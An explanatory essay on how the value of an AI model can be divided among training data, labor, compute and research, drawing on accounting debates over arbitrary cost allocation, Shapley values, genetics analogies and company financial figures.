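# Dividing an AI model's value among data, labor, compute and research

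## What is being divided, and why it is hard

Dividing an AI model's value means saying how much of it comes from, or ought to go to, each of the things that went into making the model. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, needs text to learn from, people to prepare that text and run the project, many computer chips, and methods for turning these into a useful model. A novelist whose books are in the training text can truthfully say that the model would be worse without their contribution. So can the owner of the chips, the contractor who graded the model's answers and the researcher who found a better way to train it. Economists and accountants have long argued over whether shares can be set on principle or only by bargaining in cases like this. Companies, courts and unions now have practical reasons to ask the same question about AI.

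### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the work in stages. Developers first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and clean it by removing duplicates, filtering harmful content and putting the rest into a standard format. The next stage is pre-training, when the model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training software changes the weights slightly whenever the model gets something wrong, over billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a model that has broad knowledge but does not yet work well as an assistant.

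Post-training turns it into one. People write sample answers or rate the model's own, software checks whether its math and code are right, and the developer rewards the model accordingly, a method called reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest assistants. (Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude.)

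An input here is anything developers use to make a model, and inputs fall into four groups: data, labor, compute and research. Data is the material the model learns from. Kandpal and Raffel (2025) point out in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* that developers gathered most training text from the public internet at almost no cost. Labor covers staff, contractors and the annotators who label, write and grade examples. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or more than $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

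Compute is the computing power used to develop, train or run a model. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), which cites the company's stock-market filing. Research means the methods. Some are public, such as the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most leading models still use. Others are closely guarded. When the independent evaluator METR studied how fast Anthropic's work was speeding up, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

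Data, labor, compute and research overlap. An annotator's graded answer is labor when the company pays for it and data afterward. AI systems also do more and more of the work of building their successors, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes. An experiment that an AI agent designs and runs is therefore billed as compute, though a researcher would once have done it.

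### Who wants the shares

Technical papers discuss royalties more than any other use. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose that developers pay copyright owners in proportion to what their works contributed to each picture or text a model generates. They accept that the developer should keep some of the revenue because training is expensive, but their formula divides money only among data owners and does not set the developer's share. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026) want to share value among training data, base models, later fine-tuning and users' prompts, and in *AME* they call the fair allocation of that value "largely unexplored".

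Other people want to know the shares for other reasons. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* contrasts the low wages of American data workers with the soaring profits of technology companies. Authors, newspapers and music publishers have sued developers for training on their works, and a court that rules for them may have to put a figure on the harm. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models the whole economy's output as the joint result of physical capital (including chips) and thinking done by humans or AI. A government that wanted to tax the returns to AI separately would need some way to distinguish them from other returns. A lab deciding whether to buy chips or hire researchers only needs to know how much a little more of each would add, so it doesn't have to divide the total.

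Sometimes people divide credit only to explain progress, with no money at stake. METR estimated that AI accounts for 80% of the past year's speed-up in Anthropic's research and development. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments, and that counting this extra compute brings AI's share below half. Researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, and compute is useful only if they have experiments worth running. The disagreement matters for policy because limits on research compute look more effective under Tadepalli's estimate.

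### Four meanings of "share"

"Data's share of the value" can mean how much of the value the data caused, what the people behind the data deserve, what price it would fetch, or what payment would keep people supplying it. These answers can differ greatly.

How much each input caused looks like the factual question, since we can train the model again without the data and attribute the difference to the data. But the economist John Stuart Mill argued in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that when two conditions are equally necessary for an effect, it is "unmeaning" to credit so much to one and so much to the other. He compared this to asking which half of a pair of scissors does more of the cutting, or whether five or six contributes more to thirty. Mill was writing about labor and nature, and took the extreme case in which the effect vanishes if either is missing. Training an AI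 model on less data usually makes it worse but still leaves a model, so there is at least a difference to measure.

Kandpal and Raffel try to measure what the people who wrote the training text deserve. They took 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and estimated what it would cost to pay people to write each model's training text from scratch. They assumed a speed of 30 words a minute and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, which gives a deliberately low rate of about a fifth of a cent per word. The bill still came to between 10 and 1,000 times the cost of training for most models, and 6,000 times for DeepSeek-V3. For three of the ten companies studied, it exceeded a year's revenue. The estimate is hard to dismiss as a measure of effort, but it ignores the quality of the text, so a million words of spam earn as much as a million words of textbook.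 And if effort determines what people deserve, the total they deserve may be more than there is to divide.

Price depends on scarcity. Mill noted that air has no price, though industry could not do without it, because anyone can have it for nothing, while land commands a rent because its supply is limited. For years AI developers needed web text but, like air, it was free. Under legal pressure, some developers have since signed licenses with publishers and with platforms such as Reddit, though Kandpal and Raffel found that the vast majority of training data still came from authors who were paid nothing. Meanwhile, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). An hour of a lawyer's grading probably improves a model less than all the free text on the web does, but it costs more because it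 is harder to get.

On the supply reading, contributors are owed only what it takes to keep them producing. A novel from 1990 already exists, so its author is owed nothing for it, but the next novel may depend on the money. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) argues that value now flows away from the people who produce data, and that researchers and labs risk ending up with fewer and less representative datasets. The payment needed to keep an input coming can also be well below its price, since some of those lawyers would presumably have done the work for $250.

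### A small example

An example with invented figures shows where arithmetic goes wrong in answering the causal question, even though that question looks the most like arithmetic. Suppose a model worth $100 million has three inputs: data, compute and research. Labor is not a separate input here because the annotators' work counts under data and the engineers' under research.

| Inputs brought together | Value ($ million, invented) | What the developer falls back on |
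|---|---|---|
| Data, compute or research alone | 0 | – |
| Compute and research | 40 | free data only |
| Data and research | 20 | little compute |
| Data and compute | 30 | a public recipe |
| Data, compute and research | 100 | – |

A table like this, which gives a value for every combination of inputs working without the rest, is a worth function. Proposals for paying creators also start from one. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026), which deals with creators whose characters or other intellectual property a user gives a model, assumes a value for every possible group of creators, including groups that never worked together. Such values have to be estimated. Wang and colleagues did this by further training an image model on different combinations of four painters' works, then checking how likely each version was to produce the same picture. The number of combinations grows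 from sixteen with four painters to more than a billion with thirty.

Removing only the data lowers the model's value from 100 to 40, a loss of 60. Removing only the compute lowers it to 20, a loss of 80, and removing only the research lowers it to 30, a loss of 70. Each loss is a marginal contribution, the value added when an input joins a given set of others (here, the other two). These figures correctly measure what would be lost without each input, but they can't all serve as shares of the model's value because they add up to 210, more than the 100 available to divide.

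The extra 110 comes from counting jointly produced value more than once. Of the 100, compute and research together produce 40, data and research 20, and data and compute 30, while the last 10 requires all three. Each of these amounts is lost if any one of its inputs is removed, just as Mill's scissors can't cut without both blades. Removing data, for example, loses the 20, the 30 and the 10. Adding up the losses from removing each input in turn therefore counts the 90 produced by pairs twice and the last 10 three times, which gives 2 × 90 + 3 × 10 = 210.

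None of this would happen if the inputs worked separately. Suppose data were worth 20 alone, compute 50 and research 30, and any combination were worth the sum of its members. Removing an input would then lose exactly what it was worth alone. The three losses would add up to 100, and each input could be credited with what it added. The model in the table is instead a joint product, which means its inputs work together and its value is not a sum of separate parts. In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz wrote that the inputs to team production "do not yield identifiable, separate products which can be summed", in a passage that Kling quotes in *Alchian and Demsetz on Specialization and Firms*.

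In the table, data adds nothing by itself, 20 when added to research, 30 when added to compute and 60 when added to both. Inputs that raise each other's marginal contribution are complements, and the losses from removing each one separately add up to more than the model's total value. Substitutes lower each other's marginal contribution, so their losses add up to too little. For example, if two companies each own a full copy of the data, removing one copy doesn't reduce the model's value, but removing both reduces it by 60. Paying each company the value lost when only its copy is removed would therefore give both companies nothing. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to removing one source at a time, since duplicated material is common in training data.

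The evidence on how real inputs behave is shaky. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 yearly observations on four AI labs to estimate how readily a lab swaps compute for research staff when their relative price changes. With raw compute as the input, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more compute per employee, which implies that the two are easy to swap. When the input was instead the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, the figure was close to zero. Raw compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments at that scale had become more expensive. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every lab in every year spent a third as much compute on research as on training, so neither estimate is strong evidence. Economists often call inputs "substitutes" when they are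 easy to swap in this sense. This differs from the test above, because a lab may be able to swap chips for researchers quite easily even though each makes the other more useful.

Better measurement would help with only part of the problem. *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams*, a reply to Alchian and Demsetz, distinguishes the practical difficulty of finding out what each team member adds from the impossibility of doing so when members gain from working together. In the example, every number is given, so there is no practical difficulty, but it is still unclear who should get the 10 that needs all three inputs. Some formulas, of which the Shapley value is the best known, turn any such table into shares that add up to 100. However, the accounting theorist Arthur Thomas argued that no evidence could show one such division to be right and another wrong.

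## The accounting argument that every division is arbitrary

Arthur Thomas was writing about accountants, who routinely have to divide joint amounts. Suppose a firm buys a machine for $900 and expects it to last three years. Its accounts charge part of the cost to each year, which accountants call depreciation. The firm might charge $300 a year, or it might charge $450, then $300, then $150, on the view that machines work best when new. Both methods are standard and add up to $900, but the firm's first-year profit is $150 lower under the second.

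Thomas set out his case in two studies for the American Accounting Association, *The Allocation Problem in Financial Accounting Theory* (1969) and *The Allocation Problem: Part Two* (1974). He asked what would justify choosing one allocation method over the others. The method has to give a single answer, the parts have to add up to the whole, and whoever chose the method must be able to defend it against every other method that adds up. The last requirement is much the hardest to meet. For example, machines work best when new, which is a reason to charge more in the first year but not a reason to charge $450 rather than $400.

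An allocation is arbitrary, in this sense, if nobody can give conclusive reasons for preferring it to the alternatives. How much that matters depends on how far apart the alternatives are. Thomas used the term "range of ambiguity" for how much one recipient's amount can vary with the choice of method. For the machine's first year, the range is $300 to $450 if those two methods are the only alternatives.

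### Two projects that help each other

One way to defend a depreciation schedule is to assign more of the machine's cost to years in which it earns more revenue. Thomas thought this was the only approach with a theoretical justification, and that it fails whenever the machine earns its revenue together with other things. Callen (1977), in *Financial Cost Allocations*, illustrates the problem with two invented projects, A and B, which a firm can run separately or together.

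Project A by itself costs $1,000 and brings in $278, $450 and $500 over three years, a return of 10% a year. In the first year, $100 of the $278 is the return on the investment, and the other $178 recovers part of the cost, so the year's depreciation is $178. The same calculation gives depreciation of $367 in the second year and $455 in the third, for a total of $1,000. For someone who accepts this approach, nothing so far is arbitrary. The difficulty arises when the firm runs both projects.

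| First year ($) | A alone | B alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net revenue | 278 | 94 | 450 |
| Depreciation | 178 | 54 | 227 |

The projects earn $78 more together than they would separately, and their separate depreciation charges add up to $232, while the charge for the two together is $227. If the accountant treats A as the original project and B as the addition, A keeps its $178 and B gets the remaining $49. If B counts as the original, it keeps its $54 and A gets $173. Callen remarks that giving each project half would be just as reasonable. When the firm starts both on the same day, neither is the original. Even when one did come first, it's hard to see why its age should decide which of them earned the extra $78.

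In this case, the order of the projects changes A's depreciation by only $5, which an accountant could ignore, but it changes A's share of the revenue from $278 to $356. The ambiguity grows with the amount of value that the inputs produce only together, which was all of the value in the previous section's hypothetical AI model. If data joins first, then compute, then research, they add $0, $30 million and $70 million. In the reverse order, research adds $0, compute $40 million and data $60 million. Both divisions add up to $100 million. Across all possible orders, data's share ranges from $0 to $60 million, compute's from $0 to $80 million and research's from $0 to $70 million, and there are many other methods besides adding inputs in order.

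### Why no observation can settle it

Thomas's second study added that allocations are incorrigible, meaning that no observation could confirm or refute them. Two accountants might disagree about whether A's depreciation is $178 or $173 while agreeing about the cash, the customers, the condition of the equipment and what will happen next year. Waiting could settle a disagreement about how long the equipment will last, but it couldn't settle this one. A tax office might accept one figure and so change the firm's tax bill, but the new bill would only be a result of that choice, not evidence that it was right.

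Likewise, training runs can test the entries in the AI model's worth function, at least in principle, but they can't test the shares. Two people who agree on every entry will predict the same result for every possible training run, even if one credits data with 30 of the 100 and the other credits it with 45.

Thomas concluded that accountants should stop making such allocations. This is a bigger step than it may seem, and most of the replies focused on it.

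### The replies

Callen's proposal was the most ambitious. He accepted that there were already too many methods, and that another would help only if it could be justified as the only acceptable one. He proposed the Shapley value, which averages what each project adds over every order in which the projects could join. Project A adds either $278 or $356 to the first year's revenue, depending on the order, so its share is $317 and B gets the other $133. The justification is a proof that no other rule satisfies three axioms, one of which is that projects with the same revenues and costs get the same depreciation. In the published version, Callen says that allocations are neither arbitrary nor incorrigible if the profession and the users of its statements accept the axioms. He conceded that without some such uniquely justified scheme, Thomas "is probably correct".

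This answers the charge of arbitrariness for people who accept the axioms. It also lets them debate three general principles instead of a list of payments, which is easier, particularly before anyone knows who will gain from the principles. But someone who rejects an axiom has not made a factual mistake, so Callen has made the choice easier to discuss but has not eliminated it.

Callen's reply on incorrigibility is weaker because it changes the meaning of the word. Thomas meant that no observation could show an allocation to be wrong. Callen calls a method corrigible if it alone satisfies reasonable criteria. An auditor can check whether a firm has applied the Shapley formula correctly, but no observation bears on whether A "really" earned $317.

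A smaller problem is that the result depends slightly on what the formula is applied to. Callen says that the firm can apply it to either the cash flows or the depreciation schedules with equivalent results, but B's first-year depreciation comes to about $52.50 one way and $51.50 the other, because the rate of return used in the calculation isn't additive across projects. The difference here is only a dollar, but people who agree to use the Shapley value for an AI model could still disagree about whether to apply it to the model's revenue, profit or test scores, and the shares could then differ by a lot.

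Leonard Eckel, who had served for years on a Canadian accounting standards body, argued that Thomas had assumed accounts are meant to report market values, and had then shown that allocations don't. Eckel said accountants could instead redefine income so that one particular method would serve the stated objective. Depreciation would then be whatever that method produced, much as a school's average grade is whatever the school's formula gives. Thomas answered that they agreed on the main points: allocation theory was "a wretched mess" and would remain one until accountants radically revised their notion of income.

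Choosing a method by its purpose works well if there is one purpose. Thomas later objected in *Goals for Joint-Cost Allocation* (1982) that the goals other writers had set for these allocations were incompatible. Suppose an AI company spends $90 million training a model that would bring its chatbot team $100 million in benefit and its coding team $30 million. Once the model exists, letting a second team use it costs almost nothing, so the company wants both to use it. If it charges them $45 million each, the coding team declines and the company loses $30 million of benefit. If it charges in proportion to benefit, about $69 million and $21 million, both teams accept, but each has a reason to understate its benefit. If it charges nothing, both teams use the model and neither has a reason to lie, but the company doesn't recover the cost. The company wants full cost recovery, use by both teams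 and honest reports, but each of these ways of charging fails to achieve one of those goals.

Later proposals were more modest. In *Matching and incorrigibility*, Grinyer and Kouhy (1993) started from accounting principles that practitioners already accepted and company law incorporated, and suggested changes and reinterpretations that might "alleviate" the problem. They followed this with a proposal for depreciation in *The Allocation Problem in Depreciation* (1998). Such repairs don't make the numbers truer, but they can do some good even if Thomas was right. When all firms follow the same convention, managers have less room to pick the method that makes their results look best, and readers can compare firms.

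Most accountants kept allocating. Biddle and Steinberg (1984), in *Allocations of Joint and Common Costs*, observed that a large and growing literature on how firms should allocate costs had only a limited effect on what firms did. One explanation they offered was that the proposals often overlooked why people wanted allocations.

### Bricks, mortar and rectangles

Biologists had the same argument about genes and environment at almost the same time. The geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), imagined two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. If one mixes mortar while the other lays bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. He concluded that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative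 values" to each cause's part in an individual event.

The area of a rectangle is the more familiar illustration of Mill's point about five, six and thirty. *The Nature and Nurture of Rectangles* (Tredoux, 2019) traces it to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who wrote in 1958 that asking how much heredity contributes to intelligence is like asking how much a field's width contributes to its area. *Missing compared to what?* (Feldman and Ramachandran, 2018) still relies on it.

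A difference in area between rectangles, however, can be attributed to length or width. If one field is 3 meters by 4 and another is 3 by 6, the second is 6 square meters larger, and all of that difference is due to length. Macmillan's *A geometric analogy to heritability*, a textbook figure, illustrates this with two groups of rectangles, one varying in length and the other in width. The philosopher Elliott Sober made a similar distinction in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), between asking how much each cause contributed to an effect and asking which made the greater difference.

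This helps only when one factor changes at a time. If the 3-by-4 field becomes 5 by 6, its area grows from 12 to 30. Widening it first adds 8, and lengthening it then adds 10. Lengthening it first adds 6, and widening it then adds 12. Width therefore accounts for 8 or 12 of the 18, depending on the order, and Callen's two projects had the same problem. If a developer trains the same design on the same text with twice as many chips, we can credit the improvement to compute. But new models usually combine more chips, more data and better methods, so the credit each receives again depends on the order.

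Tredoux disagrees even about the single rectangle. He argues that in a 3-by-4-meter rectangle the longer side contributes more, just as Hercules contributes more than a bee to their combined weight, and that both sides being essential doesn't make them equally important. He's right that "essential" and "equally important" are different ideas, and people who use the analogy do confuse them. But his ranking is open to question, because adding a meter to the 3-meter side adds 4 square meters, while adding a meter to the 4-meter side adds only 3. By that test, the shorter side matters more.

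Tredoux also points out that logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, since log(3 × 4) = log 3 + log 4. But shares computed from these logarithms would depend on the unit of length. The 3-meter side would get 44% in meters, 49% in centimeters, and nothing in a unit 3 meters long, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. An AI model's inputs pose a further problem because, unlike the sides of a rectangle, words of text and hours of chip time have no unit in common.

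Geneticists who could not divide one person's height between genes and environment instead asked how much of the variation in height across a population was associated with each. Lewontin also objected to this approach, because the answer depends on how much each cause varies in that population and can change when the population does. The problem disappears only when the effects simply add, like the bricks laid by two bricklayers. If every AI lab trained on the same copy of the web, data would explain none of the differences between their models, though no lab would have a model without it.

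Statisticians can still calculate shares, as long as they say which rule they are using. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) consider a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and got lung cancer. In the data they use, the risk of lung cancer was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. Taking away smoking would remove 85% of the risk and taking away asbestos would remove 79%, which add up to more than 100%. They therefore adopt a rule that gives one exposure all the responsibility where it alone made the difference, and gives each exposure half where both played a part. Under this rule, smoking gets 51.77%, asbestos 45.57% and the worker's background risk the remaining 2.66%.

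Those two decimal places come from the data, but the rule of splitting the combined effect equally does not. Smoking alone adds 0.83 points of risk and asbestos alone adds 0.55, while another 3.01 points appear only when the two are combined. If we divided the 3.01 in proportion to the separate effects instead, smoking would get about 58.5% and asbestos 38.8%. Both divisions are consistent with the same four risks. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the rule as something to fix beforehand from the legal or practical context.

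### Who can do without a division

Many decisions don't depend on shares. Suppose the developer in the AI example is offered the licensed data for $50 million. The model is worth $100 million with the data and $40 million without it, so the developer should buy the license and will end up $10 million better off. An allocation wouldn't help with this decision and could lead to the wrong one. If the accounts credited data with a third of the model's value, a manager might turn down the license because it costs more than the data's $33 million share.

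A developer who has not yet bought anything should compare the value of each possible package of inputs with its total cost. Suppose data costs $50 million, compute $45 million and research $40 million, and that removing them would lower the model's value by $60 million, $80 million and $70 million respectively. Each input is then worth buying if the other two are already paid for. But all three together cost $135 million and produce a model worth only $100 million, and no smaller package is worth more than it costs, so the developer should buy nothing. This comparison requires only the worth function and a list of prices, not a division of the value.

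Other decisions do require an allocation. Financial reporting is the standard case, because a firm that publishes yearly profits has to assign part of a machine's cost to each year. The usual definition of depreciation, which Accounting Today's *Fair value accounting is not the right answer* quotes from an accounting guide, is a "systematic and rational allocation of cost" over the asset's life. That rules out making up a new number every year but allows many different schedules. The article is a reply to two professors who wanted firms to report observed changes in an asset's value instead of depreciation worked out in advance. Their proposal would avoid the allocation for a machine with a resale market, but it wouldn't determine how much of the revenue the machine had earned.

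When a company's offices in several countries earn a profit together, the profit has to be divided so that each country can tax its own part. Lawsuits can also force a division. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), a case that Luo and colleagues discuss, a claimant had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after exposure both at work and in the general environment. The UK Supreme Court assigned full responsibility to the exposure at work, although it had raised the risk by only about 18%. The court had to reach a decision even though the causes interacted, and so must a company that has promised to pay royalties out of a model's revenue.

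Thomas allowed for such cases, writing that an allocation that is arbitrary and unsuitable for general purposes may still be highly useful for some specific purpose. If a developer pays 30% of a model's revenue to the people who supplied its data, observers can check whether novelists go on writing, whether publishers sign agreements, and whether the developer switches to cheaper text, even though nobody will ever be able to check whether 30% was the data's true share.

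## Choosing the total and the list of claimants

A developer that promises data suppliers a percentage must also choose the total it applies to. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported $16.3 billion in revenue, $3.9 billion in cash from operations, an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). A 10% share would have given suppliers about $1.6 billion if based on revenue, $390 million if based on cash from operations, $160 million if based on adjusted profit, and nothing if based on operating or net profit.

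The adjusted profit leaves out the stock the company gave its staff as pay and some charitable contributions. The net loss is the strangest basis for a royalty. Most of it, $72.4 billion, came from notes that investors can convert into stock. The notes gained value as the company did, and accounting rules count that gain as the company's loss. A share of the company would have been much better than a royalty, since press reports in October put its target valuation at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, around a hundred times its revenue for the half-year.

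Profit also depends on decisions that have nothing to do with data. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, but its operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of charges for a program that matches donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. A novelist with a share of operating profit would have been paid for the second quarter but not the third, for the same book. People who have no say in a company's spending therefore have good reason to ask for a share of revenue instead.

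### One model, five totals

The developer has reasons to resist, which the invented $100 million model can illustrate. Suppose users pay $160 million for the model over its life, and running and selling it costs $60 million, which leaves $100 million for everyone who helped to make it. The developer spends $40 million of this on compute, $30 million on research and $10 million on licensed data, leaving an operating profit of $20 million. Investors could have earned $8 million by putting their money elsewhere, so the profit after covering the cost of every input, including capital, is $12 million. Suppose also that users would have paid up to $400 million if they'd had to.

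| Total to divide | Amount ($ million, invented) | 30% of it | Data suppliers' full income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' benefit | 400 | 120 | 120 |
| Revenue | 160 | 48 | 48 |
| Revenue less running and selling costs | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Operating profit | 20 | 6 | 16 |
| Profit after covering every input's cost | 12 | 3.6 | 13.6 |

In the bottom two rows, the suppliers keep their $10 million license fee because the developer deducted it before calculating the profit. In the other rows, their 30% share replaces the fee. The same percentage gives them from $13.6 million to $120 million, depending on the row.

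The developer can't afford the two largest amounts. After paying for everything except data, it has $30 million left, so a $48 million royalty would cause an $18 million loss. Even a $30 million royalty would leave investors with nothing. Users' benefit is a sensible total for a government deciding whether to fund a public dataset, since it includes gains that nobody pays for. But most of that $400 million never reaches the developer, and estimating it means finding out what people would have paid in a situation they never faced.

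The bottom row is only as fair as the costs that the developer deducts, even though it looks the most careful. If the developer had copied the data from the web for free, the remaining profit would be $22 million, and 30% of that is $6.6 million. Suppliers who received no fee would end up with about half as much as those who did.

Another problem with real accounts is that a year's spending doesn't all go toward the models sold that year. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on compute for developing models and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. Some of the $4.1 billion presumably went into models that were not yet on sale. Subtracting all of it from 2025 revenue counts the cost of later models against the current ones. But spreading it over several years requires a depreciation schedule, with all the difficulties that Thomas described.

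### Dividing a score instead of money

Technical papers often avoid accounting by dividing a measure of performance. Wang and colleagues' royalty formula, for example, divides the logarithm of the probability that a model generates a given picture or text. Other researchers use scores on standard tests. Even models that earn nothing have scores, and a donation program can't change them.

Each contributor's share depends on the scale used to measure the model's performance. Suppose better data raises a model's score on a test from 0% to 80%, and better methods then raise it to 90%. Measured in points, data gets 80 of the 90, or 89% of the credit. We could instead measure the factor by which each improvement reduced the error rate. Data cut it from 100% to 20%, a factor of five, and methods cut it from 20% to 10%, a factor of two. On a logarithmic scale, which turns these factors into amounts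 we can add, data gets 70%. Both scales describe the same test results, and it isn't obvious which one should be used to set a royalty.

Scores also depend on the task. When Wang and colleagues used medical abstracts as the target, a collection of European Parliament texts made a negative contribution, so its owner would get nothing under their formula. The same collection might be valuable to a translation company. A developer that pays by score would need to weight every task by what customers pay for it, which requires the revenue figures it was trying to avoid.

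### Cost shares and value shares

Dividing the value in proportion to each input's cost is attractive because invoices record those costs. Epoch AI's breakdown covers Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Share of spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
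| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including everything else | 15% | 23% |
| Everything else | – | 27% | 15% |

The Anthropic column relies on press reports of the company's projections, and Epoch AI calls it somewhat speculative. The later stock-market filing is firmer evidence. The revenue and operating loss that EconoTimes took from it imply operating costs of about $17.0 billion for the first half of 2026, 53% of which went to compute and infrastructure. None of these breakdowns lists data separately. Any payments for data fall under staff or everything else, and text the companies copied for free isn't counted.

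An input's cost share can change while its contribution stays the same. In the invented example, compute accounts for half of the $80 million the developer spends on making the model. If chips were half the price, compute's share would fall to a third, but the model would still be useless without them. Similarly, at Anthropic, compute and infrastructure cost $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, as Parekh calculated in *AI* (2026). These ratios don't measure how much of the revenue compute produced, since the first is more than the entire revenue.

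Costs can also rise without adding value. Anthropic said its short-term compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its long contracts. It also can't cancel 70%, by value, of the large infrastructure deals that Tully examined in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). If demand falls, it will pay for idle chips, and compute's share of costs will rise.

A developer that pays $40 million for compute presumably expects it to add at least that much value, and in the example it adds $80 million when combined with the other two inputs. The price a well-informed buyer pays for an input is therefore a minimum for what it adds to the others, but doesn't determine its share of the total.

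### How valuers and tax authorities do it

Accountants already divide the earnings of joint assets when one company buys another. They have to value what the buyer bought, including assets that nobody sells separately, such as secret technology. For the most important of these, they often use the excess-earnings method. The valuer forecasts the earnings of the business and subtracts a charge for every other asset that helps to produce them (the contributory assets), as if the business were renting those assets. The valuer then credits the remaining earnings to the main asset and converts them into a present value. The US Treasury published an early version of this method in 1920 to value the goodwill that brewers and distillers lost through Prohibition.

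Suppose an AI business earns $30 million a year after running costs and tax, and a buyer wants to value its training methods. The servers are worth $100 million and investors expect 8% a year on such equipment, so the buyer subtracts $8 million from the earnings. The dataset is worth $40 million, so at 10% the buyer subtracts another $4 million. The staff would cost $30 million to recruit and train again, so the buyer subtracts $3 million at the same 10% rate. That leaves $15 million a year for the methods.

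Now suppose the valuer treats the dataset as the main asset. If the methods are worth $60 million and carry a return of 15%, the charge for them is $9 million, which leaves $10 million for the dataset. Data earns $4 million a year as a contributory asset and $10 million as the main one, because the main asset is assigned all the income left after the charges, much like the project that joined second in Callen's example. Valuation standards prevent double counting by restricting the method to one asset for each stream of income, but the valuer still has to choose that asset.

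Valuers also have to choose the rates of return and guess how long the methods will stay ahead of rivals. They check that the returns on all the assets average roughly what investors expect from the whole business, though many sets of rates would pass this check. Because the business pays no rent for free web text or published research, whatever these add to its earnings is credited to the main asset.

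Multinationals have a similar problem when subsidiaries in different countries develop a product together. Under guidelines from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, each subsidiary should report the profit it would have made by dealing with the others as an independent company. If each contributes something unique and valuable, there may be no comparable deal to copy, so they can use a profit split. In a contribution analysis, they divide the whole profit according to the relative value of the work each did, the assets it used and the risks it took. In a residual analysis, each subsidiary first gets the market rate for its routine work, and they divide only the remaining profit this way.

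Suppose an American subsidiary designs a model, a British one builds the dataset, and they make $100 million between them. At market rates, their routine work, such as running servers and handling sales, is worth $12 million for the American subsidiary and $8 million for the British one. If they divide the remaining $80 million in proportion to what each spent on development, $60 million on methods and $20 million on data, the American subsidiary gets a total of $72 million and the British one $28 million. If they divide it in proportion to the number of specialists each employs, and both employ 200, the totals are $52 million and $48 million.

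The OECD's guidelines allow measures such as spending and headcount if they track the value contributed, but that value is what is in dispute. An earlier step, deciding what counts as routine, also requires judgment. Chips look routine because their rental prices are public, but Anthropic's two prices for comparable compute show that even chips may not have a single market rate.

Both procedures work best when most of the inputs have a market price, because only the remaining value is then in dispute. They divide earnings among assets a company controls or subsidiaries it owns, so they leave out a novelist whose book the developer copied from the web.

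### Who counts?

The four meanings of "share" lead to different lists of claimants. A list of causes would include everyone whose work the model depended on, even authors who died centuries ago, while a list of people to pay so that they keep producing would leave those authors out. The law can also require a company to consider people's interests without giving them a claim to its revenue. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Novelists may well be among those people.

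The invented example already assumes a list of claimants. Data and compute can produce a model worth $30 million with a public recipe, so "research" must mean the developer's own unpublished methods, and the people who wrote the recipe are not claimants. The people who wrote free text aren't claimants either, since compute and research can produce a model worth $40 million using only free data. If data meant all text, research meant all methods and compute meant every chip, removing any one of them would lose the whole $100 million.

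The people who write open-source software and published papers are the hardest claimants to justify leaving out. Their work is a non-rival input, which many developers can use at once without using it up. They chose to give it away, no developer gains an advantage over another from something they all have, and paying for the 2017 transformer paper now can't affect whether it was written. These are good reasons not to owe these contributors payment, but they don't show that the contributors added nothing. Leaving them off the list credits the value of their work to the claimants who are on it.

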